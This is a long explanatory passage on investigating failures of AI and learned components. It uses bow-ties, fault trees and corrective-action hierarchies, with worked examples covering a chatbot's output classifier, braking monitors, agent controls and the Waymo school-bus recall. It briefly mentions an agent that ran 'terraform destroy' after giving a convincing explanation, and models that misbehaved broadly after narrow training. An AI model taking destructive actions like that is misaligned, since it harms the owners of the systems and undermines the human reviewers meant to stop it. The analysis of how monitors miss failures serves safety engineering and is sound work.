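The output classifier compares each reply with the policy file, so it still works if the policy is missing from the prompt. If the file is out of date, however, the classifier approves replies that repeat the outdated policy, which is why it is absent from the second row. Because the classifier is independent of the other two threats but not of this one, the analyst has to test independence separately for each threat.

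Now suppose a customer asks how long they have to "bring back" a coat they got as a present. The policy is missing from the prompt, and the chatbot answers 90 days. The customer brings the coat back on day 60, shows a screenshot of the reply, and gets no refund. The investigator asks four questions about each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Was it present? | Was it triggered? | Did it work as designed? | Could it have stopped this case? |
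|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Yes | No. It looks for "refund" and "return" | Yes | Not with those words |
| Detector for unfamiliar questions | Yes | No. Many customers ask about presents | Yes | No |
| Output classifier | Yes | It ran, but gave the reply 0.41 when the threshold was 0.5 | Yes | Yes, with a threshold of 0.4 |
| Staff review | Yes | No. Staff see only the replies that the classifier flags | Not tested | Yes, if staff had seen the reply |
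| Email with the real deadline | No. The shop had planned it but never built it | – | – | Yes |
| Managers honour the displayed deadline | Yes | Yes, by the screenshot | No. The manager on duty had never heard of the rule | Yes |
| Payment limit | Yes | No. The chatbot issued no refund | Not tested | No |

The last three rows are ordinary barrier analysis. One safeguard was absent, one failed because of poor training, and one concerned a different consequence.

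The first four rows are less familiar, because the chatbot displayed the false deadline even though nothing was broken. They also contain fewer layers than they seem to. The output classifier and staff review form a single barrier, because staff never see what the classifier misses. Within that barrier, the classifier detects, the staff decide and the software withholds the reply. If the shop wants a second barrier, staff have to read some replies that the classifier has passed.

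ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, says in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2022) that bow-ties are most valuable for hardware and simple systems with little software or human involvement, and that they carry a significant risk of oversimplifying highly automated systems. The chatbot's diagram has this problem because its separate boxes do not show that the classifier and the chatbot use the same policy file, or that the classifier passes work to the staff.

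### A valve that sticks and a classifier that misses

When a valve fails to close, investigators look for a departure from the design. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a trip is supposed to stop the flow before a tank overflows. It might fail because nobody inspected it, or because maintenance staff put it back into service incorrectly. Either finding would explain the failure, and the plant's staff would know what to change.

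The output classifier worked as designed. If it misses half of all false deadlines in tests, the shop should have expected a miss, and there is nothing to repair. Johnson and colleagues distinguish a barrier's condition at a particular time from its inherent strength, which is how effective it is when it meets its specification. They describe a colour code for condition, with green for a barrier that is "in place, available and effective". An investigator could easily colour this classifier green on the day it let the false deadline through, because the code rates condition and the classifier's problem is low inherent strength.

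In a fault tree, a valve that sticks on 1 per cent of demands has the same failure probability as a classifier that misses 1 per cent of bad replies. But the valve's failure usually has little to do with which delivery is filling the tank, and a repair restores the valve. A deterministic classifier, like the car's detector, misses the same reply every time, so the investigator needs to know whether this reply was easy or hard to classify.

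A classifier's miss is also harder to notice than a physical guardrail's failure. As dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) points out, a physical guardrail that fails usually leaves visible damage where it gave way. A reply that a classifier wrongly passes looks the same in the log as one it rightly passes.

The investigator can instead check whether the miss rate has changed. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 planted false deadlines through the classifier every month. If the true miss rate is 50 per cent, the classifier should miss between about 469 and 531 of them in 95 per cent of months. If it missed 620 in the month of the complaint, something has made it worse, and the investigator can look for a cause much as they would with a valve. If it missed 510, it was performing as usual, and the investigator should ask who accepted a 50 per cent miss rate and what they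 expected to catch the false deadlines it missed.

The planted replies can also show where the classifier is weak. If it missed 38 of the 40 replies about presents, the 50 per cent average was the wrong figure for this customer.

Such tests are harder to build for rare events. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the energy company Equinor note in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025) that plants have plenty of data from normal operation but little from incidents. A barrier's miss rate is therefore least certain for the incidents it is meant to stop.

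### Misses, false alarms and late answers in automatic braking

A learned barrier can also cause harm by raising a false alarm or by slowing down the component it protects. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) uses fault trees to weigh these effects before deployment. In the paper's simulated car, a neural network detects vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and an out-of-distribution detector checks the same images. The car brakes if either one raises an alarm, and ignores any output that arrives after the deadline.

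The fault trees have two top events:

- **The car does not brake for a hazard.** AND gate:
  - The network misses the hazard OR answers late.
  - The monitor raises no alarm OR answers late.
- **The car brakes for nothing.** AND gate:
  - There is no hazard.
  - The network OR the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor makes the first event less likely and the second more likely. It can cause the second even when it is right, because an unfamiliar image of an empty road is still an image of an empty road. Yuhas and Easwaran give a missed hazard a severity of 3, since it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking a severity of 1, since another car may hit this one from behind:

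Risk = 3 × P(missed hazard) + 1 × P(needless braking)

An invented example shows how a monitor's false alarms can outweigh the benefit of the hazards it catches. A car's network processes 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a hazard. Without a monitor, the network misses 10 hazards, answers late on 5 and raises 9 false alarms. If a missed or late hazard counts three times as much as a false alarm, the risk is 3 × 0.015 + 0.009 = 0.054. The monitor shares the network's processor, which makes 3 more answers late, but it catches half of the resulting 18 failures, leaving 9. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 900 harmless images, there are about 18 false alarms in total and the risk falls to 0.045. If it flags 5 per cent, there are about 54 and the risk rises to 0.081, so the car would be safer without the monitor.

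In the actual study, the monitor helped. The researchers searched for the combination of image sizes, alarm thresholds and monitor type with the lowest risk, without using more computing time than the best system without a monitor. With a deadline of 250 milliseconds, the risk fell from 0.6337 to 0.2104. The "42.3 per cent" reduction in the abstract is the difference between these two scores, and the reduction relative to the starting risk is 67 per cent. With a deadline of 200 milliseconds, no combination was feasible on their hardware.

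Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which must therefore have occurred on between 10.5 and 21 per cent of images. At four images a second, that means at least two false alarms every five seconds, which would make the car undrivable. The images contained a lot of simulated heavy rain, and a real car would probably wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but the fault tree treats each image separately.

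The calculation also assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently when both produce their outputs in time, because the researchers trained them separately. But the training images for both came from the same 20 video clips. They also share a camera and a processor, so the monitor is not an independent barrier by the process-safety test. After a crash, an investigator should check the timing of both outputs as well as their content, because a correct alarm after the deadline would have had no effect.

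### Barriers that depend on conditions

A bow-tie diagram normally shows a barrier as equally effective in all conditions. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives each barrier a probability of success that depends on current conditions, and recalculates the risk while the vehicle is moving.

Their main example is another simulated car. The threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path, and the top event is that the car approaches one of them at an unsafe speed. The preventive barrier is a neural network that steers and sets the speed from camera images. After the top event, emergency braking based on radar can still prevent a collision. For one threat, the calculation is:

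Collisions per minute = threats per minute × P(network fails) × P(emergency braking fails)

Suppose the car meets one obstruction a minute. In clear weather the network might fail with probability 0.1 and the emergency braking with probability 0.2, which gives 0.02 collisions a minute. With a blocked camera and heavy rain, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.5, and the rate rises tenfold to 0.2.

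To estimate the network's success against vehicles, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenarios, each with one such threat. They recorded whether each of three cameras was blurred or blocked, along with a score for how unusual the images were. The six yes-or-no conditions alone have 64 combinations, so 300 scenarios provide fewer than five for each. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each condition separately and combined the results, assuming that the conditions are independent. For each yes-or-no condition they used Laplace's rule, counting only the scenarios in which that condition had a given value:

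P(success) = 1 − (failures + 1) / (scenarios + 2)

With no failures in 10 scenarios, this gives 0.92 instead of 1, a sensible precaution for a barrier that has simply not failed yet.

The researchers then compared predicted and actual collisions in 608 simulation runs across 46 scenes. The car crashed 0.829 times a minute on average. Predictions that changed with conditions fitted the results clearly better than this fixed average, even though the researchers had calculated the average from the same crashes. Predicted rates above one collision a minute tended to be too high. The researchers also mention using a few of 46 generated scenes to estimate the probabilities, so they may have tested the predictions partly on scenes they had used to make them.

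Data from a car that crashes almost once a minute is plentiful but a poor guide to a car that crashes once in a million miles. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random scenarios would rarely produce failures in a more refined system. The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increase the processing time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. Yuhas and Easwaran's example showed that such a delay can itself be a hazard.

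The method assumes that barriers fail independently once the conditions are known. This is better than assuming independence in all conditions, because the model can include rain as a reason for both the cameras and the radar to perform badly. The model still leaves out any shared cause that nobody has listed. After an accident, an investigator could enter the logged conditions to estimate how likely each barrier was to work. If emergency braking works 80 per cent of the time on average but only 50 per cent in that rain, its failure is much less surprising.

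### What developers put in their bow-ties

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM, each from a different product team. In interviews of about an hour, each developer drew a bow-tie for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The last column of this table applies the process-safety test, which was not part of the study:

| Control | Developers | Does it count as a barrier? |
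|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows and restricted outputs | 15 | Yes, if ordinary code enforces them |
| Checks on the agent's actions, often by another model | 14 | No, but they reduce the failure rate |
| Traces, notices and source references for users | 13 | No. They depend on the user noticing a mistake |
| Filters on data entering or leaving | 11 | Usually not, but they reduce the failure rate |
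| Limits on which data and tools the agent can access | 9 | Yes, if the limits are outside the model |
| Narrowly defined or temporarily unavailable tools | 8 | Yes, for actions that no remaining tool allows |
| Human approval or revision | 7 | No, but it reduces the failure rate |
| Time limits | 3 | Yes, against an agent that never stops |

How a team implements a control matters more than its name. For example, one developer's agent must never combine a confidential sales database with a Google search. This rule is a hard limit only if the software blocks the combination, because the agent may not follow a rule that is only in its instructions. Another developer said of such rules that "the constraints are not really constraints".

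Of the 35 developers, 22 said that reducing risks raised engineering costs, partly because teams had to maintain the controls after release. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many were themselves language models, so they could give different answers to the same question, and one developer described this as adding "another point of failure". Thirteen said that mature controls did not exist yet. One developer used a disclaimer as a control and called it "a crappy solution". Ten had trouble assessing the risks, often because nobody could say what the correct answer was.

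The controls that pass the test, such as fixed workflows and fewer tools, also make an agent less useful, and 12 developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and maintaining performance. This may explain why teams add so many model-based checks, which let the agent do more.

The study records what developers said they had built but does not record how well it worked. The developers all worked for one company and had experience reducing such risks, so teams elsewhere may have fewer controls. An investigator could use a bow-tie like theirs as a list of controls to check, but would first have to confirm that each was running on the day of the failure.

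### The reviewer who has seen the answer

Companies often put a person after the model as the last safeguard. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* does this in a fault tree for a hospital where a model looks for tumours in scans and physicians use its output to choose a treatment. The model contributes to a wrong prescription through an AND gate:

- **A wrong model output leads to a wrong prescription.** AND gate:
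  - The model's output is wrong.
  - The physicians do not notice.

The paper calls this gate the most important part of the tree. In principle, the hospital could concentrate all its checks on the physicians and tolerate an unreliable model. The gate would also justify a lower risk score. The "non-robust model" scored 240 partly because it was rated 10 out of 10 for being hard to detect. Reducing that rating to 2, for instance, would cut the score to 48. But the paper warns that one check may not be enough, and recommends several barriers and regular in-house tests of the model.

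All of this depends on how often physicians notice a wrong output, and the paper has no data on that. It also does not test whether the two events are independent. They may not be, because a faint tumour may be hard for both the model and the physician to see. A physician may also look less carefully at a scan that the model has labelled clear, an effect called automation bias.

Evidence from other settings is limited and mixed. As mentioned under redundancy, images on which every model failed did not seem inherently harder for people, which suggests that a human reviewer could catch some errors that all the models make. At DataTalks.Club, though, Grigorev could have stopped the agent but found its explanation for using `terraform destroy` logical. Ringstad and colleagues list over-reliance on AI as a well-documented risk but give no figures. They also criticise approaches that treat human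 oversight as the ultimate barrier and assume that it is feasible.

A hospital can measure both effects with its own physicians. Suppose they read a set of scans that all contain a tumour:

| Scans | Model's answer shown? | Tumours the physicians miss |
|---|---|---|
| All | No | 10% |
| Only those on which the model misses the tumour | No | 20% |
| The same scans | Yes | 40% |

In this invented example, the miss rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent because scans that are hard for the model are also hard for physicians, and from 20 to 40 per cent because the physicians see the model's wrong answer. Different physicians should read the scans in the last two rows, so that nobody remembers them. If the model misses 5 per cent of tumours, multiplying by the physicians' ordinary miss rate gives 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 50 missed tumours in 10,000. The correct calculation uses the last row and gives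 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 200 in 10,000. The AND gate is still correct, but its second event has to be "the physicians do not notice, *given that the model was wrong and they saw its answer*".

After a missed tumour, an investigator should find out when the physician saw the model's output and whether they looked at the scan at all. The paper mentions a treatment decision that is not based on a specialist's review of the images. In that case, the reviewer shown on the hospital's diagram did not act as a barrier.

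This kind of dependence can arise even when the model does not appear on the bow-tie diagram. Ringstad and colleagues describe a system that diagnoses a plant's condition to help operators during a flood of alarms. The operators are the barrier, and the model weakens that barrier if they accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Guardrails and layers

University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) announces a white paper that questions whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. The people at dxw who wanted to drop the word thought it could give clients a false sense of security. Johnson and colleagues object to bow-ties with dozens of barriers for the same reason. A guardrail on a cliff road is a single object that either holds or breaks. A client can't tell from the word which replies a classifier misses,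 or whether anything else would catch them.

People usually justify guardrails by saying that nobody relies on just one. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and it can work with imperfect layers. If two filters each stop 90 per cent of bad replies and fail independently, only 1 per cent get through. Even if the second filter stops only 30 per cent of what the first misses, it cuts the share that gets through from 10 to 7 per cent, which may well make it worth adding.

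This is a good argument for using layers, but it does not make any of them a barrier in the process-safety sense. It also depends on an extra layer doing no harm, but a monitor can delay the component it protects, and a reviewer may check a reply less carefully because a filter has already passed it. York's criticism therefore applies mainly to how people describe and count guardrails.

A bow-tie can include layers that reduce the failure rate without stopping every failure, provided the analyst labels them that way and writes a figure beside each one. The figure should be the share of bad outputs that the layer stops, counting only those that got past the earlier layers. For the second filter in the example, that is 30 per cent, even if its supplier correctly advertises 90. To measure it, the team has to run the first filter's misses through the second. An investigator can start with the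 reply that caused the harm.

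## Judging the strength of corrective actions

After the false refund deadline in the bow-tie example, the shop could add "bring back" to the input filter's keywords, which would catch this customer's wording and little else. It could instead stop the chatbot from answering refund questions, which would prevent every false deadline. Both are corrective actions, changes made after an investigation to keep the failure from recurring. Hospitals have a standard way of ranking such actions by strength, and researchers have studied which ones hospitals choose.

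### The action hierarchy

*RCA2*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guidance on hospital investigations, sorts corrective actions into three levels of strength. Stronger actions depend less on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed this ranking, called the action hierarchy, in 2001 from one that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

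| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that physically cannot connect to the wrong device; removing unnecessary steps from a process |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculate a dose independently; computer alerts for drug interactions; checklists |
| Weaker | One nurse calculates a dose and another reviews it; warning labels; new policies; training |

The two ways of checking a dose are on different levels, probably because a nurse who has seen a colleague's answer is more likely to accept it, just as the physician is more likely to accept the model's answer after seeing it.

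IHI asks every investigation to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. It accepts weaker actions as temporary measures, but considers an investigation failing if it produces only those.

### What hospitals choose

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviews 302 analyses from eight years at one US teaching hospital. Of these, 106 included proposed solutions, with 499 solutions in total. (The abstract gives 731, but the paper's percentages fit 499.) The most common were training (20 per cent), changes to a process (19.6 per cent) and reminders of existing policy (15.2 per cent). After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

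Other researchers have graded recommendations with the Veterans Affairs criteria. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covers every analysis of the most serious events in one Australian state's public hospitals over about five years. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) covers a sample of investigations from three states. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) covers reports by England's national investigation body.

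| Study | Investigations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 22 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

In the first of these studies, 165 of the 227 analyses contained no strong recommendation. The English figures, which look worst, cover only 39 recommendations, most of them made to national bodies that work mainly through policy and guidance. Investigators told Peerally and colleagues that they had deliberately weakened some recommendations because the organisations receiving them called the originals unachievable. IHI instead advises investigators to propose the most effective action they can think of and let senior managers decide whether it is worth the cost.

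These grades are predictions of how well an action will work. None of the studies in the review *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* had comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. The hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied left objects inside patients 25 times in the eight years, despite investigating every case. That is consistent with weak actions failing, but about three cases a year among 35,000 operations are too few to show whether any particular action helped. The case for the hierarchy rests mostly on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

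### An adaptation for learned components

The hospital version lists software modifications as intermediate. A new line in a prompt and a retrained network could both qualify, so the ranking would be little help in choosing between them. Its criterion also needs changing, because models fail on inputs that nobody tested and seldom by forgetting a procedure. A more useful criterion is how much the action still relies on the learned component, or on a person watching it, to get the next case right. The following table adapts the hierarchy on that basis. It is not part of IHI's guidance, and the placings are based on reasoning rather than data on recurrence.

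| Level | Action | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Remove a permission, such as an agent's ability to delete production data | The model cannot take the action, whatever it writes |
| Stronger | Add a deterministic interlock, such as code that refuses late refunds | Engineers can read and test the rule, and the model cannot override it |
| Stronger | Withdraw the function from a setting, such as driverless operation near schools at certain hours | The component never meets the inputs in question |
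| Intermediate | Retrain, and run a regression test (a check that what worked before still works) | It can remove the weakness, but the evidence covers only the inputs tested |
| Intermediate | Narrow the conditions of use, for example by having the car hand over in fog | Something still has to recognise the fog |
| Intermediate | Add an independent check, such as a thermal camera | It catches some failures and misses others |
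| Weaker | Edit the prompt | The model may not follow the new instruction |
| Weaker | Add a warning | The user has to read it and notice the mistake |
| Weaker | Retrain on the failing examples alone | The model may learn those examples and nothing more general |
| Weaker | Promise more monitoring | It finds the next failure without preventing it |

The stronger actions are also the most likely to pass the process-safety test for a barrier. Like barriers, they are strong only against the event they block, and only if that event cannot happen another way.

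Undoing a change can deserve a higher rank than it has in the table. Deleting the word limits from Claude Code's system prompt was only a prompt edit, but tests had already linked those limits to worse results. Adding an instruction and hoping the model will follow it is a much weaker action.

### Why a fix to a model is hard to trust

Retraining is harder to verify than a mechanical repair such as replacing a leaking brake seal. A mechanic can check the new seal by repeating the test that found the leak, and has no reason to check the headlights. Repeating the original test doesn't give the same assurance about a retrained model, and retraining can also change unrelated answers because it adjusts numbers that the network uses for every input. A line added to a prompt can have similarly wide effects because the model processes it in every conversation.

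The fix may also cover the reported case but miss its variants. If engineers retrain the car's detector on the image from the accident, it will very likely find the pedestrian in that image, but this is no evidence that it will find someone else in a dark coat. Even a fix aimed at a plausible cause can be too narrow. OpenAI's withdrawal of the Nerdy personality, for example, was too narrow a fix for the goblins.

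Unwanted side effects can get past a developer's tests, as happened with Claude Code's word limits. In a more extreme case, OpenAI trained models on wrong answers in a narrow domain, and the models then misbehaved widely. These examples show that both problems occur, but not how often a typical fix causes them.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had both problems with one behaviour. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

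| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it |
| 17 October | The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all the affected cars |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about a letter from Austin's school district listing 19 illegal passes |
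| 10 December | Waymo reports a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a feature that keeps its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off. The feature had not caused this problem before. The report does not state how much of this software is learned, but any model update could fail in the same way, with an improvement to one function breaking another that nobody had changed.

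The fix stopped the software from ranking avoiding obstruction above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The December recall added no remedy because every affected car already had the November software. News reports that describe the update and the recall as two failed attempts therefore count the same fix twice.

It is less clear whether that fix failed. Austin ISD, the school district, complained that five of the 19 violations it reported came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. But the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

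That doesn't explain the January case. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, says in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the car stopped correctly. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

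If the failure is defined as "the car moves off to avoid obstructing a bus", this was a new problem, and the November fix may have worked perfectly. If it is defined as "the car passes a school bus that is loading children", the failure recurred. The district used the broader definition, and an investigator should too, because the danger to a child crossing the road is the same whatever makes the car pass the bus. In fault-tree terms, Waymo had closed one branch under an OR gate, so another branch could still produce the failure.

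Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district's figures can neither confirm nor refute this. Its letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the total had reached 24 by mid-January, an increase of five in about seven weeks. If holidays left five weeks of school in that period, the old rate would have produced about 7.5 violations. Even with no improvement, there would be about a 24 per cent chance of seeing five or fewer.

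Later evidence also conflicts. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin had already counted its 19 by then, so the regulator must be including many others. However, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Eight months without a citation would be impressive if the cameras and police were as active as before. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

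A stronger action was available throughout. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, a district official told The Texas Tribune (2026). The official added that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Cars that share software all keep the same fault until the company changes that software.

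Waymo's best defence is a comparison with human drivers. The company told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January case. If Waymo withdrew its cars and parents and taxi drivers replaced them, children might be no safer. But the crash figure covers driving in general, so Waymo should produce one for driving around school buses if it wants to use this defence near schools.

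### Testing a fix

An investigator can't judge a fix by its level in the hierarchy alone. Taking the following four steps in order would expose most of the problems described above.

A team should write down the failure class, the set of cases the fix has to cover, before anybody builds the fix. Otherwise the team can later narrow the class to whatever the fix solved. The class should describe the event, not the suspected mechanism. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026. In November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The two defects may be unrelated, but the second is a recurrence if the class is "driving where the road is closed" and a new failure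 if the class is "entering construction zones".

**2. Tests on unseen variants.** Someone not building the fix should write or collect the variants and keep them out of the training data. The variants should include other ways the same event could happen. For the buses, that means cases in which the car asks for help and gets a wrong answer.

**3. Regression testing.** The team runs the old and new versions on the same broad set of inputs and checks every answer that changed, because average accuracy can hide new failures. If a fix corrects 30 answers in 1,000 and spoils 25 others, accuracy still rises by half a percentage point.

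Suppose the shop adds a line to its chatbot's prompt giving the 30-day limit for presents. The results might look like this:

| Test | Conversations | Wrong deadlines before | Wrong deadlines after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's original question, repeated | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| New questions about presents | 200 | 60 | 44 |
| New questions about other refunds | 200 | 30 | 29 |
| Questions about faulty goods, which have a one-year limit | 200 | 4 | 22 |

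On new questions about presents, the improvement is small enough that it could be chance, and the chatbot now tells many customers with faulty goods that they have only 30 days. A team that tested only the original question would conclude that the fix had fully worked. The shop should drop this fix and have ordinary code insert the deadline from the policy file, though it would still have to keep that file up to date.

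**4. Set a date to look for recurrence.** IHI recommends making one named person, not a committee, responsible for each action and measuring both whether people carried it out and whether it worked. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from a society of healthcare risk managers, suggests a follow-up meeting within 60 days and audits to confirm that the change has lasted 12 to 18 months.

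For a learned component, the failure rate should determine how long to wait before judging whether a corrective action worked. If there had been 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without one would show with 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/n rule, that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by 90 per cent would take 20 school weeks without a violation. Few developers leave a model unchanged for that long, and a new version can bring the fault back, so the tests for every release should include the variants from step 2.

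### When a weak fix is the right first step

Building a strong fix takes time, and people may get hurt in the meantime. Waymo decided on its software change on 30 October 2025 and began installing it six days later, outside its normal release schedule. Waiting until engineers had considered every way a car could illegally pass a school bus would have left the known fault on the road. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. OpenAI likewise edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce flattery while it was still restoring the older model.

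This is a good reason to make the weak fix at once, but not to stop there. A quick fix makes the failure less visible and a stronger fix easier to postpone. In Hibbert and colleagues' study, all the recommended actions were weak in 31 of the 227 analyses. A temporary fix should therefore have an expiry date and a named replacement, and the investigation should stay open until the replacement is in place.

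The argument also applies less well to software than to hospitals. Replacing a hospital's revolving doors takes months, so a warning sign is a sensible stopgap. With a learned component, the strong action is often the quickest. An administrator can revoke an agent's access token in minutes, and a taxi company can keep its cars off certain streets at certain hours without retraining anything. Such actions reduce service, but when a failure could kill somebody, it is usually better to withdraw the function, build and test the fix, and then restore the function. California took the first of these steps in November 2026, when it barred driverless taxis from its freeways.
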